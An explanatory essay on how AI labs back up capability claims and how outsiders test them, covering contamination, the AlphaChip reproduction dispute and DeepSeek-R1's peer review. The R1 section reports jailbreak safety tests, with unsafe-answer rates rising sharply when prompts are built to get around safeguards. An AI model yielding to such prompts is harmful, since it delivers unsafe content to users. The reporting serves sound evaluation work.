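# How AI labs show their work and how skeptics test their claims

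## What it means for a lab to show its work

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) regularly announce that one of their systems can do something new, such as repair software unaided or solve a hard problem in mathematics. A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can do a given thing, usually at a stated level. Such claims already inform decisions about patients, defendants and applicants, according to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a paper on how test scores go wrong.

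Whether an outsider can test a lab's claim depends on what the lab releases with it. Computer scientists call these releases artifacts. *Artifact Review and Badging*, the Association for Computing Machinery's scheme for labeling papers that have passed extra review, defines an artifact as any digital object that the authors made for a study or that the experiment generated, such as software, scripts, input data, or raw results. In AI, artifacts also include a model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it responds), transcripts of people's sessions with the model, and proofs that a computer can check.

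### What a skeptic can learn from each kind of evidence

The least a lab can offer is a statement with nothing to support it. At the September 2026 launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, though definitions differ. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He gave no definition, test or threshold, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no test of AGI is generally accepted. A skeptic can do little with such a statement except ask what it means. OpenAI did publish a long list of test scores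 for Astra, which gave outsiders narrower claims to examine.

A demonstration shows that the system did something at least once, but not how the lab chose the example. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) opens with a sped-up video of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solving all six levels of a puzzle game. Across all the public games, the same model with the same settings scored 38.3%, against an estimated 48% for the average human tester. OpenAI printed both figures, but a viewer who saw only the video would have formed a much higher opinion of the model.

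A paper without artifacts describes a method and reports results. A skeptic can check whether the comparisons are fair and whether the numbers support the conclusion. To go further, the skeptic has to rebuild the system from the description. A failed rebuild is hard to interpret because the claim may be false or the paper may have left out an important detail.

Releasing code, data or weights removes much of that ambiguity. Reproduction means getting the same result from the original artifacts. In the early 1990s, for example, researchers who processed seismic recordings began publishing their complete data and code so that colleagues could run the code and check whether it produced the same picture. Replication means getting a consistent result from a new implementation or new data, as when several laboratories measure the same physical constant and their values agree within the margin of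 error. Both examples come from the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which warns that some fields use the two words with the opposite meanings. ACM did so until 2020, when it swapped its definitions, as *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains.

Reproducing a result by rerunning the lab's code is a limited test, because a bug in the code will produce the same wrong answer on anyone's machine. But working code also lets a skeptic run an ablation, which means removing one part of a system to see how much that part contributed. Open weights, which anyone can download and run, let a skeptic put new questions to the model, but they don't reveal what it was trained on.

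A lab can report a score on a benchmark (a standard set of questions) that someone else wrote, but the score means little if the questions or answers were in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* compares this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with the answer key, except that nobody can inspect what an AI has seen. One example is SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that every frontier model it tested could write out, for certain tasks, either the original human fix or verbatim details of the problem.

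*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports similar behavior in a test of four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, on 20 benchmarks. After seeing a few sample questions, some models produced other questions from the same test, with options and answers, that were not in their input. The paper proposes recomputing each score with every leaked question marked wrong. If a model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly and 15 of those 80 had leaked, its score would drop to 65. This probably overcorrects, since the model might have solved some of the 15 anyway, but it gives a lower bound on the score.

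The usual defense is a held-out test set, questions that the test's owner keeps from the developers. It stops only one route to an inflated score, since an agent with internet access may still look up answers during the test. Even a clean score is hard to interpret without knowing the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may use. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the puzzle games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to the 38.3% above with the same model weights.

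OpenAI employees ran that comparison themselves, so it was not independent verification, which is a check by people the claimant neither employs nor directs. ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, did check the next model independently. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from ARC Prize's own runs on games outside the public set, with a separate score for each of two harnesses.

Some results can be checked without trusting anyone. If a model finds the factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to check the answer. If it writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, a computer can check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind. Checking the result also doesn't reveal how many attempts failed, how much help the model had, or whether the answer was already in print.

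Those questions are about the process, and a lab can answer them most fully by letting outsiders in. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with access inside a lab comparable to that of staff, which may include unreleased models and internal records. Everyone else has to rely on the assessor's report, and on the terms the lab and the assessor agreed for publishing it.

### Why science expects openness

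The expectation that researchers will open their work to critics is much older than AI. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists hold one another to. The first three require scientists to judge claims by impersonal criteria, treat findings as common property, and answer to their peers rather than to private interest. The fourth, organized skepticism, gives them an institutional duty to suspend judgment and examine beliefs by empirical and logical standards, whatever their temperament.

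Merton thought fraud was rare in science, and that the likely reason was that fellow experts could check the results, not that scientists were unusually honest. He also saw that this control would weaken when claimants deal mainly with laypeople, who often cannot tell a spurious claim from a genuine one. A lab that announces a breakthrough at a press briefing, with no paper for specialists to check, is close to the situation he described.

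The philosopher Karl Popper concluded that a scientific theory must rule something out, and that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that he came to this view by comparing Einstein with Freud. Einstein's theory implied that light bends toward massive bodies, and Arthur Eddington's observations in 1919 could have shown that it does not. But Popper thought no human behavior could contradict Freud's psychoanalysis.

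Capability claims often fall short here because of the word "can." If a lab claims that its model can prove difficult theorems, one failure doesn't refute the claim, since the model might succeed on the next try. The claim becomes risky, in Popper's sense, once the lab names the tasks, the number of attempts, the harness and the score below which it would withdraw the claim. Popper accepted that an apparent refutation may come from a faulty measurement, and OpenAI made that argument about the 13.3%. But he objected to rescuing a failed prediction by adding assumptions afterwards. Committing to a harness in advance is the simplest way to keep a legitimate correction from becoming such a rescue.

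### Mossel's refutability gap

In *The Refutability Gap*, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026) argued that many prominent claims about reasoning by large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) fail Popper's test. The theorems and algorithms that labs report usually come with the message that a machine discovered something new by reasoning much as a person does. Mossel disputed that message, not the results themselves.

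The first difficulty is establishing that a result is new. Labs train their models on enormous private collections of text that no public tool can search. A searcher with such a tool might still miss an earlier version of the result in different wording or another language. Labs also keep updating their models, so even the original team, with a complete transcript, may be unable to reproduce the result.

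Without the transcript, readers can't tell how much of a discovery came from the scientist's prompts. The transcript of a single chat may not be enough, because many systems carry summaries from one chat to the next. Labs also seldom report failed attempts, or what the same researchers could have achieved with the same resources and no AI. Without that comparison, a claim that AI sped up the work is unsupported.

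Mossel proposes requiring labs to publicly release the training algorithm, the training data with an effective search tool, the model, and the full transcript. For claims about efficiency, Mossel would also require a list of the people involved, their effort, and the main resources they used.

This reading of Popper is open to challenge. His logical test is whether some possible observation would contradict the claim, and a claim of novelty passes it. A librarian who finds the same proof in an old journal has refuted the claim without seeing any training data. Mossel could answer that Popper also wanted observations that different people can check, which a secret data set does not allow. Either way, if the data is hidden, a skeptic may find a refutation by chance but cannot search where one would most likely be.

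Many questions don't require the full list. Checking a proof requires only the proof. Measuring how much humans contributed requires the transcripts, and measuring reliability requires access to the model and a record of its failures. Only assessing novelty requires the training data, which labs may keep secret even when they publish the weights.

### An announcement with nothing to test

In December 2025 Integral AI, a company founded by two former Google researchers, issued a press release from Tokyo announcing "the world's first AGI-capable model." It defined AGI as a system that can teach itself new skills in unfamiliar domains without existing data sets or human help, does so without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects, and uses no more energy than a person learning the same skill. The company reported a successful test in which robots learned new skills in the real world without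 supervision.

The press release identified none of those skills. It didn't give the number of trials, the energy used or any scores. It named no outside tester and came with no paper or code. It mentioned an "interactive sandbox" but described no experiment that a reader could run there. The chief executive, Jad Tarifi, explained more of the theory in an interview that month, describing a system that plans, acts, generates its own training data and "dreams" to consolidate its memories. The interviewer, Nikola Danaylov, called the claim credible in *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?* (2025), but that write-up contains no test results either. These omissions don't show that the claim was false, but they left skeptics nothing to test.

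Integral AI could have changed that with a modest release. It could have let outsiders choose the skills after its engineers had stopped adjusting the system, then published the complete logs, including failures, and a list of what would count as an unintended side effect. The energy criterion is the easiest to make precise. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain, at 20 watts, uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in 90 minutes. If only the brain's energy counts for the person, a robot learning a skill that takes a person 90 minutes would have to use no more than 0.03 kilowatt-hours in total, which an electricity meter could verify.

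Prothean Systems, another company that announced it had surpassed AGI, made more specific claims, which fared worse when checked. It claimed to have solved all 400 tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark, in 0.887 seconds. *Notes on Prothean AI*, by the software blogger aphyr, points out that the benchmark has 1,000 training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks, so there was no set of 400 to solve. Prothean also put a demonstration online and advertised it as using no servers. When aphyr typed in a question and watched the network traffic, the page queried Wikipedia and exchanged messages with a hosted database. By Popper's standard, Prothean's claims were better than the other company's because anyone with a web browser could show they were wrong.

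### Why labs withhold

Labs have reasons for secrecy even when they have nothing to hide, and the most obvious is competition. Axios reported that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 specialized chips, and a company that spends that much has little wish to share its methods with rivals. The conflict between secrecy and openness is old. Merton thought the scientific norm of shared knowledge was incompatible with treating technology as private property, and he quoted an American court's ruling that an inventor "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public." Of the items on Mossel's list, competitors would most want the training algorithm and data. Transcripts reveal much less, so competition is a weaker excuse for withholding them.

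Misuse is a separate worry because a model that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders, and a lab cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. OpenAI first offered Astra only to select customers and said it had built in safeguards against security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Some models are never released to the public. Restricting access can be convenient for a lab even when the danger is real, because it also keeps skeptics from testing the model.

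Even when a lab is willing to share its work, cost limits how much outsiders can check. Few could repeat a training run on 100,000 chips, even if they had all the code. Testing a finished model is far cheaper, but the cost is rising. *GardenBench* (2026), which proposes a lightweight daily test, cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking frontier models grows by 3 to 18 times a year. One pass of the Holistic Agentic Leaderboard, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, cost $40,000. A university group may be able to pay for that once, but not for every new release.

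Keeping test questions secret helps keep the test valid. Once a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. A full transcript of a test session would also expose the questions, so Mossel's demand for complete transcripts conflicts with the need for held-out tests. But when the questions are hidden, as *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) discusses, outsiders cannot look for errors in them and may not know who paid for them. They have to trust the test's keeper instead of the lab. Publishing a sample is a partial remedy. ARC Prize has put 25 of its puzzle games online for anyone to play, and scores models on others that it holds back.

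## Google's chip-design paper and the attempts to reproduce it

Scientific journals ask outside specialists to review a paper before publishing it. These referees can question the authors and demand changes, but they often have to judge the results without the code or data behind them. That is the underlying cause of a dispute, now in its sixth year, over a Google system for laying out computer chips.

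*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature*, reported that the system took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers, who needed months. Google later named the system AlphaChip.

### How AlphaChip lays out a chip

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a computing unit. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memories, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. If the wires between connected parts are too long, the chip may waste power or run too slowly. The macros are the hardest to place because they are big. A human designer positions them, waits up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate the layout, and tries again.

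AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to choose the actions that earned more. It starts with an empty grid, on average 30 cells by 30, and places one macro at a time, largest first. For each macro, a neural network gives every grid cell a probability, a filter excludes the cells where the macro wouldn't fit, and the program picks one of the remaining cells at random according to those probabilities. After the last macro, a simpler program places the standard cells, which are grouped into a few thousand clusters to save time. It treats wires as springs that pull connected parts together, and it pushes overlapping parts apart.

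Only then does AlphaChip receive its reward:

reward = −wirelength − λ × congestion − γ × density

The program estimates wirelength by drawing the smallest rectangle around each set of connected points and adding up half of each perimeter. Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is in the busiest tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly the parts are packed. The weights λ and γ determine how much congestion and density count. The reward is only a proxy for the quality of the finished chip, because the commercial software that measures that quality is far too slow to score the tens of thousands of layouts the system needs to learn from.

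The team pre-trained AlphaChip for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and then trained it on a new block for up to six hours. On Ariane, an open-source processor, the pre-trained system reached a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than one without pre-training.

### What the paper claimed

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five TPU blocks that it had not seen in training. They compared its layouts with those that Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU, and with the output of RePlAce, a leading academic program. AlphaChip's slowest signal was the least late on all five blocks. On the first, it was 84 picoseconds late, against 136 for the engineers' layout and 374 for RePlAce's. But the engineers' layouts had a smaller total delay across all late signals on three of the five blocks. Wirelengths were close, with AlphaChip's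 shorter on three blocks and the engineers' slightly shorter on two. These figures fit the paper's phrase "superior or comparable" better than the word "superhuman," which Google adopted later.

RePlAce took less than an hour, but its layouts for three of the blocks were unusable by Google's criteria for timing and congestion. The team also tried simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout. It keeps every improvement and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, but less often as the run goes on. Annealing produced layouts with 14.4% more wire and 24.1% more congestion on average, even though it used more processor-hours (2,880 against 1,920).

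That comparison leaves out the pre-training. The paper counts one graphics processor (GPU) as ten ordinary processors. By that rule, pre-training took about 19,200 processor-hours, ten times as many as the run on the new blocks. Google could spread that computation over many later blocks, but a company with one chip to design could not.

### What Google released

| Date | What became public | What outsiders still lacked |
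|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | A preprint | Code and data |
| June 2021 | The *Nature* paper, with an offer of code "upon reasonable request" | Code and the TPU blocks |
| January 2022 | Circuit Training, a code repository with Ariane as an example | The TPU blocks, the pre-trained weights, and readable code for two functions |
| September 2024 | An addendum in *Nature* and the weights of a model pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks | The TPU blocks and readable code for the two functions |

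The preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), already claimed that the method matched or beat human experts. Four years later, Google DeepMind announced the weights in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* and also offered a repository. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, Google DeepMind researchers said the repository could fully reproduce the published methods.

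An outsider can run AlphaChip on a new circuit but can't reproduce the comparison with human engineers, because the five test blocks are confidential. Google supplies two of the functions, which calculate the proxy score and place the standard cells, only as finished programs that outsiders can run but not inspect. In late 2025, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues still described both the code and the data as incomplete in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*.

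The released code, Circuit Training, also differed from the paper. The paper set the congestion and density weights in the reward to 0.01 each, while Circuit Training used 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density. Google engineers advised the critics to use 0.5 for both, so a poor result could come from the wrong settings.

### Dissent inside Google

The first challenge came from a group of Google employees, including the engineer Satrajit Chatterjee, who drafted a paper called *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*. The draft reported that a properly built annealing program outperformed AlphaChip. In early 2022 Google declined to publish it. According to a court declaration quoted in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), the internal review committee concluded that the experiments did not support the draft's claims, and that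 a successful rerun of AlphaChip on the same data cast doubt on the draft's figures for AlphaChip.

Google dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022. He sued, alleging retaliation for objecting to what he called misleading claims about the technology during talks over a large cloud-computing deal. The complaint also alleged that the committee was chaired by people who reported to Jeff Dean, a senior author of the *Nature* paper. In July 2023 a court found the allegations legally plausible and allowed the case to proceed, without deciding whether they were true. A Google investigator said in a declaration that Chatterjee had admitted having no evidence of fraud.

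Outsiders can't tell from this who was right about the annealing, because the dissenters used an internal version of the software and the committee's check was also internal.

### The San Diego tests

Andrew Kahng, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, was the senior author of RePlAce, reviewed the Google paper for *Nature*, and wrote the commentary that accompanied it. Kahng, Chung-Kuan Cheng and others then tested the released code and presented the results in March 2023 in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*.

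The team ran Circuit Training on open-source processor designs and compared it with annealing, RePlAce, human layouts and a commercial program from Cadence. After placing the macros, they used commercial software to complete the wiring and measured the result. Human layouts, annealing and the Cadence program generally did better than Google's method, which did beat RePlAce on the proxy score.

That September, *Nature* attached a note to the Google paper saying that its performance claims were in question and under investigation. The journal also retracted the commentary in which Kahng, one of the paper's referees, had endorsed the work. Kahng had since learned more about the methods, and Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported that his assessment had changed.

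In *The False Dawn* (2023), the chip-design researcher Igor Markov combined the San Diego results with those of the dissenting Google draft. He concluded that AlphaChip lagged behind humans, annealing and commercial software, and that the *Nature* paper had withheld most of the inputs needed to check it. A later version, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024. Goldie and colleagues replied that Markov had not disclosed that he co-authored the Google draft and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. ACM has since attached a notice to the article saying that it is investigating the content and the transparency of the disclosures. Those are good reasons to give little weight to Markov's summary, but they don't affect the San Diego measurements.

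In April 2024 *Nature* finished its own investigation. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting." In September the journal published the addendum and removed its note without a public explanation. The outcome counts against the allegations of misconduct, but the journal did not publish a new comparison with other methods, so outsiders had no new way to check the performance claims.

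### The authors' objections, tested

Goldie and colleagues argued that the San Diego team had never tested the real method. They objected mainly that the team had skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, stopped training too early and chosen outdated chip technology. Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with these objections in mind, and a peer-reviewed journal accepted the new version in December 2025.

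**Pre-training.** Goldie and colleagues compared the omission of pre-training to testing AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, before it had seen a game of Go. The objection was serious, but Google had weakened it in January 2022 by writing in its repository that training from scratch on Ariane gave results "comparable or better" than the pre-trained ones in the paper. For the new study, Cheng and colleagues used the pre-trained weights that Google had since released. On three versions of Ariane, starting from those weights was not noticeably faster than starting from scratch. On an artificial design with 532 macros, the pre-trained model succeeded where training from scratch failed completely. Goldie and colleagues were therefore right that pre-training can matter, but even with it, AlphaChip did not beat annealing on that design.

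**Computing power.** The first study used 8 GPUs and 26 processes to collect experience, while Google used 16 GPUs and 512 processes. Cheng and colleagues raised the number of processes to 256 but kept the 8 GPUs. Both sides cite the same 2022 paper by Google researchers. Goldie and colleagues cite it to show that more GPUs give better layouts, but the experiment they reproduce used at most eight. In the same paper, the Google researchers also recommended the batch size that the San Diego team used. More collection processes mainly make training faster, so the team trained for longer.

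Google's authors pointed to training curves that were still falling, or had jumped upward, when the team stopped, as signs that training was unfinished. The new study doubled the training from 200 rounds to 400 and restarted failed runs at least twice in nearly every case. It also found that, of two runs with the same machine, data and random seed, one could produce a good layout and the other could fail.

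The first study used 45 and 12 nanometer (nm) manufacturing technologies, while Google works at 7 nm and below, where wiring gets congested sooner. Cheng and colleagues added tests with an open academic version of 7 nm technology. The table gives the total wire length in meters after full wiring, and lower is better.

| Design | AlphaChip, Google's weights | Annealing | RePlAce | Cadence | Human |
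|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| BlackParrot | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.72 | 6.10 | 6.52 |
| MemPool Group | 27.2 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 23.3 | 24.6 |

AlphaChip used more wire than every other method except the human layout of Ariane. It was also slower on the 45 nm version of BlackParrot, where it took 64 hours with 8 GPUs and hundreds of processor threads, while annealing took 11 hours without GPUs and the Cadence program took 20 minutes. But AlphaChip had less total delay than annealing in more than half of the nine combinations of design and technology.

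This answers the objection only in part, because an academic 7 nm kit is not a real production process. A stronger test used Google's own public example, Ariane in a commercial 7 nm technology. Cheng and colleagues' AlphaChip run reached a proxy score of 0.761, compared with 0.787 for Google's run in the repository (lower is better). This is good evidence that they set up the software correctly. Annealing scored 0.750 on the same example and used 14% less wire.

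The AlphaChip authors also objected to comparisons with commercial software released years after their method. To check whether this mattered, Cheng and colleagues ran the 2019, 2020 and 2021 editions of the Cadence program on the 7 nm Ariane design. All three produced layouts with at least 12% less wire than AlphaChip's.

A deeper problem is that the proxy score can be only weakly related to the quality of the finished chip. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts with good scores and checked whether better scores went with better finished chips. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, was 0.40 for wirelength but only 0.09 for total delay. Goldie and colleagues had replied to a similar finding in 2023 that weak correlations are normal in machine learning, and that the team behind that finding had left out layouts with worse scores. *Delving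 into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up with Google co-authors, had also found that the method's shortcuts did little harm to the feedback. Leaving out poor layouts does tend to lower a correlation, but a designer choosing among good layouts needs the score to show which of them will make better chips.

One disagreement did end in Google's favor. In 2023 the San Diego team found that AlphaChip's layouts used up to 10% less wire when an earlier design step supplied rough starting positions, which suggested that the system benefited from help the paper had not made clear. Google's authors removed those positions in their own test and saw no loss of quality. Cheng and colleagues then repeated their 2023 experiment with the newer code, on a different version of Ariane, and no longer found an advantage from the starting positions.

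### "We use it in production"

Google's other main argument is that it builds real chips with AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and 7 in Axion, a processor for data centers. Markov had suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support the paper's claims. Goldie and colleagues called this absurd, saying that the TPU is a multibillion-dollar project and that its engineers took a long time to trust the system.

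They are probably right about the motive, because it would be strange for a company to damage its most important chips to defend a journal article. Production use is therefore evidence that the layouts work and that demanding engineers found them acceptable, which outsiders could not learn from any benchmark.

Production use is much weaker evidence that AlphaChip is better than the alternatives. Google hasn't said how many blocks its engineers tried AlphaChip on but then laid out another way, or how well a modern annealing program would have done on the same blocks. Production layouts also include other steps. For the first TPU, the team improved AlphaChip's output with simulated annealing, which shortened the wires by about 1% on average. MediaTek, an outside chipmaker, has said that it extended AlphaChip for its most advanced chips. That statement is stronger evidence than Google's own,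 but without published measurements it has the same limits.

Google has comparative evidence from a blind study it ran on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020. The engineer responsible for each block ranked layouts without knowing who or what had made them, and seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. The test was well designed, and its result is the opposite of San Diego's. Both results could be correct if AlphaChip does especially well on TPU blocks, which resemble its training data. But Google's staff ran the study on private designs, and the authors say that software licenses prevented a public comparison with the commercial programs, so outsiders cannot check the scores.

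### What a fuller release would have settled

Releasing the five test blocks and their human layouts would have settled the most, because critics could have run annealing and commercial software on the same designs where Google reported its advantage. Releasing the 20 training blocks would have helped with another dispute. Markov alleged likely contamination between the training and test blocks, which Google's authors deny, saying he offered no evidence. Neither side can prove its case to outsiders while the blocks are secret.

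Google could also keep its own chip designs private and test AlphaChip on public ones. The chip-design researcher Patrick Madden told *Communications of the ACM* in 2024 that if the system works, "Google could run the benchmarks themselves." Goldie and colleagues respond that they have used public designs, including Ariane in the *Nature* paper and a set of contest circuits in the 2021 follow-up. But the *Nature* paper used Ariane to compare versions of AlphaChip with each other, not with humans or rival programs.

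Parts of the critics' work have also been hard to check. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the circuit files behind the 2023 results and never got them. For the new study, the San Diego team has published its code, scripts and data, and other researchers have independently replicated its annealing results. But the study's 12 nm tests still depend on a manufacturer's confidential technology, and it reports only scaled figures for them.

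More data would not have settled every dispute. Engineers can reasonably disagree about whether to prefer shorter wires or better timing, and circuit files contain no evidence about why Google fired Chatterjee.

As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* claims by anyone outside Google. Researchers are still pursuing the approach. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticizes AlphaChip for learning too little from each attempt and proposes learning from expert layouts instead. Also in 2026, the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the start-up Partcl ran an open contest in which every entrant placed macros on the same public circuits within a fixed time. The winner's account, *How team Archgen Ranked First*, reports an average score of 0.9507 on a verified leaderboard. The contest made methods easy to compare,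 but it ranked entries by proxy cost, so the results don't show how good the finished chips would be.

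## DeepSeek-R1, with open weights and published peer review

When *Nature*'s referees judged Google's chip-design paper, nobody outside the company could run the system. Four years later the journal published a paper on R1, a language model that anyone could already download. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, China, had released the model's weights in January 2025 with a preprint. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that the model matched o1, OpenAI's model for mathematics, coding and other problems that take many steps. The US stock market fell sharply after the release.

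DeepSeek also released R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, and six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. It published software for running the models, but not its training code or most of its training data. In September 2025, *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), with a peer review file. DeepSeek also added a long appendix to the preprint.

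### The training recipe

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers usually show such a model many worked solutions before they try reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that step for R1-Zero. It gave the model problems with known answers and told it to write out its reasoning before answering. A program then compared the model's final answers to math problems with the correct ones and ran its code on test cases. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, whether or not the reasoning made sense, and the model earned a separate reward for following the format.

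The algorithm that turns these rewards into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of the group:

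advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes the text of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the text of answers with a negative advantage less likely. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. Ignoring the format reward, the formula gives these values:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
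|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 or 1 | 0 | no signal | no signal |

GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a rare correct answer. When all the answers are wrong, the model learns nothing, so the method works only if the base model can already solve the problem sometimes. Some later methods, such as the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), discard groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. GRPO also limits, or "clips," how much one update can change the probability of an answer, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

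DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, using 32 questions per step. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

R1 was more polished than R1-Zero, and people played a larger part in making it. DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style that human annotators had helped rewrite and check. After a round of reinforcement learning, it trained the model on about 800,000 more examples, most of them correct solutions generated by an earlier version. A final round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning. Only R1-Zero was trained by "pure reinforcement learning," a phrase press reports often applied to R1.

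### What the referees changed

R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to the referees, DeepSeek described the model in less humanlike terms and added detail about its methods, the kinds of training data it used, and safety.

The first of these changes was incomplete. The published paper still includes an "aha moment," in which R1-Zero interrupts a calculation with "Wait, wait" and starts again. The authors still describe this as showing "the power and beauty" of reinforcement learning, but in the appendix they warn that R1's vivid first-person reasoning may win unwarranted trust, and that it mostly reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers rather than humanlike intelligence.

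The safety results are more informative. DeepSeek asked several models 1,120 risky questions, first directly and then inside "jailbreaks," prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table shows the share of answers that a version of GPT-4o rated unsafe.

| System | Direct questions | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
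| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The filter searches conversations for risky keywords and sends matches to another DeepSeek model for review. It runs on DeepSeek's own service, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the system in the first row unless they build a filter themselves. The rival companies' figures include whatever filters those companies use, so comparing them with R1's weights alone is somewhat unfair to R1, but it is the relevant comparison for anyone deciding whether to install the weights. Guo and colleagues summarize R1's inherent safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That fits the results for direct questions, but under jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing the figures that show this.

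Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review. But he still did not accept that R1's written reasoning reveals how it solves problems. The reward depends on the final answer, so training reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including the tangents and dead ends.

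### Scores and methods that outsiders could test

DeepSeek published enough detail for others to rerun R1's tests. It specifies 16 H800 chips, which are expensive but within reach of a well-funded laboratory. For AIME, the company sampled 64 answers to each question, allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and averaged the results. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 exam, against 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek took the o1 score from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so that score depends on OpenAI's testing.

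Contamination was a reasonable worry because the 2024 exam took place several months before the July 2024 cutoff for V3-Base's training data. DeepSeek says it removed any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or solution, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. It also concedes that this method misses paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 may be contaminated.

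The 2025 exam is a better test because it took place after DeepSeek had released the weights. R1 averaged 11.3 out of 15, or 75%, compared with 12.0 for o1. DeepSeek ran this test itself, but the weights are fixed and public, so others could easily have exposed an exaggerated score.

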